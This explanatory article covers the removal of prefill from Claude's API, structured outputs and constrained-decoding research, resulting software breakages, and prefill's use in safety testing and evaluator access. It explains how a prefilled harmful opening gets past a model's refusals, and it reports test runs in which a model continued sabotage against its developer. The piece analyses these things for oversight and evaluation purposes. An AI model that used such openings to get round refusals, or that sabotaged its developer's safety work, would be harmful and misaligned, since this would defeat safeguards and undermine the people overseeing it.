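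A reply that reaches the length limit can also end halfway through an object. The model may return "Conversation Topic 3" when the list contains "Conversation topic 3", with no error. The grammar cannot enforce limits on a number's value or a text's length. Most of Anthropic's code libraries move these rules into the field's description, and some check them after the reply arrives.

Developers can also get labels by giving the model a tool with a fixed list of them, but they can no longer force Anthropic's newest models to call a tool. Structured outputs are therefore safer for those models, though they use a few more output tokens than prefilling, where the model wrote only the label.

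### Speed, cost and the quality of the answers

Using a schema adds delays and charges that prefilling a bracket did not. The first request with a new schema is slower because the API has to compile it. Anthropic gives no typical delay, but it stops any compilation that takes longer than 180 seconds. It keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after the last use, so the delay has little effect on a program that sends the same schema all day, but it slows every request from a program that builds a new schema each time. Anthropic also adds a short system prompt about the format, which the developer pays for, and changing the format partway through a conversation invalidates the prompt cache.

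Researchers disagree about whether a forced format makes answers worse. In 2024, Tam and colleagues found that models reasoned less accurately when they had to follow a JSON schema than when they wrote free text, and several later studies attributed the loss to preventing the model from choosing certain tokens. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the apparent loss came from comparing different prompts and output formats.

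They start with a short proof. Hold the model's reasoning fixed, and suppose that the correct answer fits the format. Let P be the probability that the model writes this answer without a grammar, and let Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₙ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step along the way. With the grammar, the probability of the correct answer is:

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Z is never greater than 1, so the grammar can't make the correct answer less likely. But in the proof, an answer is correct only if it is in the required format, and the proof does not cover schemas that change how the model reasons.

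Nguyen and colleagues then tested eleven open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several names. It either reasoned inside a JSON object or reasoned freely, after which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the answer as plain text:

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, with a grammar | Free reasoning, no grammar for the answer | Free reasoning, grammar for the answer |
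|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1% | 62.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6% | 84.1% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison because they use the same reasoning. The grammar raised accuracy for every model, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Reasoning inside JSON did clearly worse on four of the six models, although the larger model's help may explain part of that gap. Across the whole study, the most reliable gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules that excluded impossible answers, such as those of the wrong type or length.

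*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives a less favourable account, in which a grammar distorts the output whenever the model would put little probability on valid text. Suppose a model starts its reply with word A 90% of the time and word B 10% of the time, and that only a tenth of the replies starting with A would fit the format, but all of those starting with B would. Without a grammar, 9% of replies are valid and start with A, and 10% are valid and start with B. A developer who discards invalid replies and tries again therefore gets B slightly more than half the time. With a grammar, the model still starts with A 90% of the time, because A breaks no rule, and the grammar then forces the rest of the reply into the format.

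The two papers are compatible. In this example, a valid reply is at least as likely with the grammar as in a single free attempt, but if the correct answer starts with B, retrying without the grammar works much better. This supports Anthropic's advice to first ask newer models for the format in plain words, with retries, and to use structured outputs where that isn't reliable enough.

*The Hidden Cost* proposes that the model first write a draft with no format constraints, then produce the formatted version with the draft in context. The model has to write its answer twice, but on a set of school mathematics problems, this method raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with one billion parameters, and from 49.4% to 73.9% for one with 1.5 billion.

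Larger models usually produce the requested format anyway, so a grammar should distort their output less. Recent Claude models can also reason in a thinking block before they answer, which largely replaces a draft. The common workaround of adding a "reasoning" field to the schema is risky on Claude, because Anthropic warns that it can trigger a refusal for reasoning extraction.

### Why an instruction leaves the model free to refuse

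ProAndMax wrote a wrapper that turns a prefill into an instruction in the system prompt, and says that "the output is the same". That is often true for harmless requests to a model that follows instructions well. But the model has to write the opening itself, so a program that adds the opening back will duplicate it unless the wrapper removes one copy.

Instructions and prefill differ most when the model is inclined to refuse. An instruction, like an inserted turn, can change the probability of every token but fixes none of them. If an instruction lowers the first invented model's chance of refusing at the first token from 0.95 to 0.90, harmful answers rise from 2.3% to 4.6%, compared with 45.6% after a one-token prefill. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, where asking for a given opening almost never worked. A provider that removes prefill can therefore recommend instructions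 without restoring the same way around refusals.

Neither quoting an interrupted reply in a user message nor using structured outputs can force specific words into the middle of ordinary prose. Given a quoted reply, the model may continue from the right character, but it may also repeat a line or add an introduction. In the OpenAI forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, one developer called this kind of continuation "more 'happenstance' than stable".

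Anthropic also suggests running the request again, which avoids having to join two parts but costs more. At Fable 5.2's prices, generating a 10,000-token reply costs 40 cents. If the connection drops after 9,000 tokens, sending those back and generating only the last 1,000 costs about 11 cents, excluding the original prompt and any thinking. The difference hardly matters for a short answer, but developers generating long programs have lost a cheap and exact method with no equivalent replacement.

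### What broke after Claude 4.6

Many reported failures came from software that accidentally put an assistant message last, not from deliberate prefills. In *Discourse AI*, a support thread about a bot for online forums, a user reported that the bot had worked well with Claude 4.5 but failed with the prefill error on 4.6.

The trouble in Google's Antigravity lasted longer. Other users joined the *Bug* thread, including one who had lost 500 credits and another who had had the problem for at least three months. A separate report, *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, records the same error on 28 May, sixteen weeks after Opus 4.6 launched. The users reasonably blamed Antigravity, since Anthropic had documented the rule, but they paid for the failed sessions and could not fix the software.

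The fix is small. Agno released its version on 2 April, eight weeks after the launch, and it covers Claude on Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Vertex AI, and through LiteLLM. Agno adds the word "continue" by default, and an Antigravity user found that typing it by hand also helped.

Adding "continue" works well after a complete message, because the model only needs a new turn. After a deliberate prefill, such as a single bracket, the model may write a second bracket or reply with a question about what to continue. The developer then gets a badly formatted reply, which is harder to notice than an error. These threads don't show how many applications failed, but they do show that the change affected people who had never heard of prefill.

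### Prefill as a testing tool

Safety testers use prefill to find out what a model does after a bad start, which may be too rare to wait for. The chance of seeing a complete failure is:

chance that the model starts × chance that it continues once it has started

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 never started sabotage on its own but continued it in 14% of runs. If it started sabotage once in 10,000 runs and continued it at the same 14% rate, a tester who waited for the whole sequence would need about 71,000 runs, on average, to see it once. A tester who supplies the start needs about seven. Supplying the start measures only how often the model continues, not how likely the failure is in real use. The model may also detect that it didn't write the supplied text.

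Anthropic's own investigator models can still use prefill. For the Mythos 5 audit, Anthropic also prepared 86 scenarios from real internal sessions that gave the model a particularly good chance to undermine the company or its safety work. The model picked up each session partway through.

Outside testers can do some of this with inserted turns, which every customer can still use. But they can't measure how a new Claude model continues a half-written answer. Qi's test with harmful openings of different lengths is the most direct way to check whether refusals are still shallow, and it requires a prefill. They also can't use an inserted turn to write the beginning of the model's reasoning.

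### Which outside testers can prefill

Anthropic says partial-turn prefill is "not generally available to external users", which leaves room for exceptions, but it has not published a list of them. The institute's sabotage tests suggest that the institute had special access, because some of the invented histories included reasoning, which ordinary customers cannot write.

Other testers have received less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed Mythos 5.1's skill at AI research before the model's release in September. It had ten business days of API access with visible reasoning, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). Prefill matters little for assessing this skill.

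In the autumn, both companies agreed to let some evaluators work inside their offices. Their published terms describe access in broad categories, and whether it includes prefill is partly a matter of inference:

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator gets | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Very likely |
| METR at OpenAI | Sampling from saved versions of a model in training, and experiments to elicit bad behaviour | Likely |
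| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models, with tools and computing power for its own tests | Likely |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and the use of some of its own testing software | Possible |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of the models' internal activity | Unclear |

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic's own testers routinely use prefill, so these six probably can too.

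At OpenAI the terms are narrower. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has six people there for four months under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments within one large training run. It would be hard to do that well without supplying the start of some replies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does not mention prefill. Transluce, a nonprofit, can ask for more access during its six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

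OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz agrees. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Vetted access as a middle course

A provider could offer prefill only to testers it has vetted. The models can still continue a prefill, as Anthropic's audits show, so the server would only have to skip one check for approved accounts. The provider would also have to verify applicants and watch for stolen keys, but a few hundred known accounts are much easier to monitor than the general public.

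Full embedded evaluation is far more expensive. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That money pays for much more than testing replies. Evaluators also follow training and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they need to be inside the company to do that. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst failures arise during development, when no outsider has an account. Permission to prefill a released model would not help with those failures, but it would help with a narrower task that METR considers necessary after an incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.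 The obvious way to do this is to replay a session up to the moment before it went wrong.

The existing programmes suggest who would qualify. Anthropic asks participants to have expertise in testing advanced models and to own no shares in the company. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An established organisation can meet these conditions, but a doctoral student with a good idea for an experiment would probably struggle to.

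Vetted testers also give up some freedom to publish. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Results from prefill tests should need less redaction because a refusal rate gives rivals little help, although the most effective prefills would help attackers.

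The most serious objection is that the company under test chooses its testers. Independent researchers discovered and explained much of what is publicly known about prefill attacks, working without permission on models that anyone could use. They can now study prefill only on open-weight models and, on Anthropic's own platforms, two older Claude models. Those models are good enough for studying how prefill works in general but are poor evidence about the newest closed models, since Anthropic's audits show that resistance to inserted turns can get worse from one release to the next.

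Researchers can still test the inserted turns that customers can send, so losing prefill hinders them less in judging misuse by customers than in judging whether safety training has become deeper. If Anthropic reported that its next model almost always stopped complying when its reply began harmfully, only the company and the testers it had approved could check the claim.
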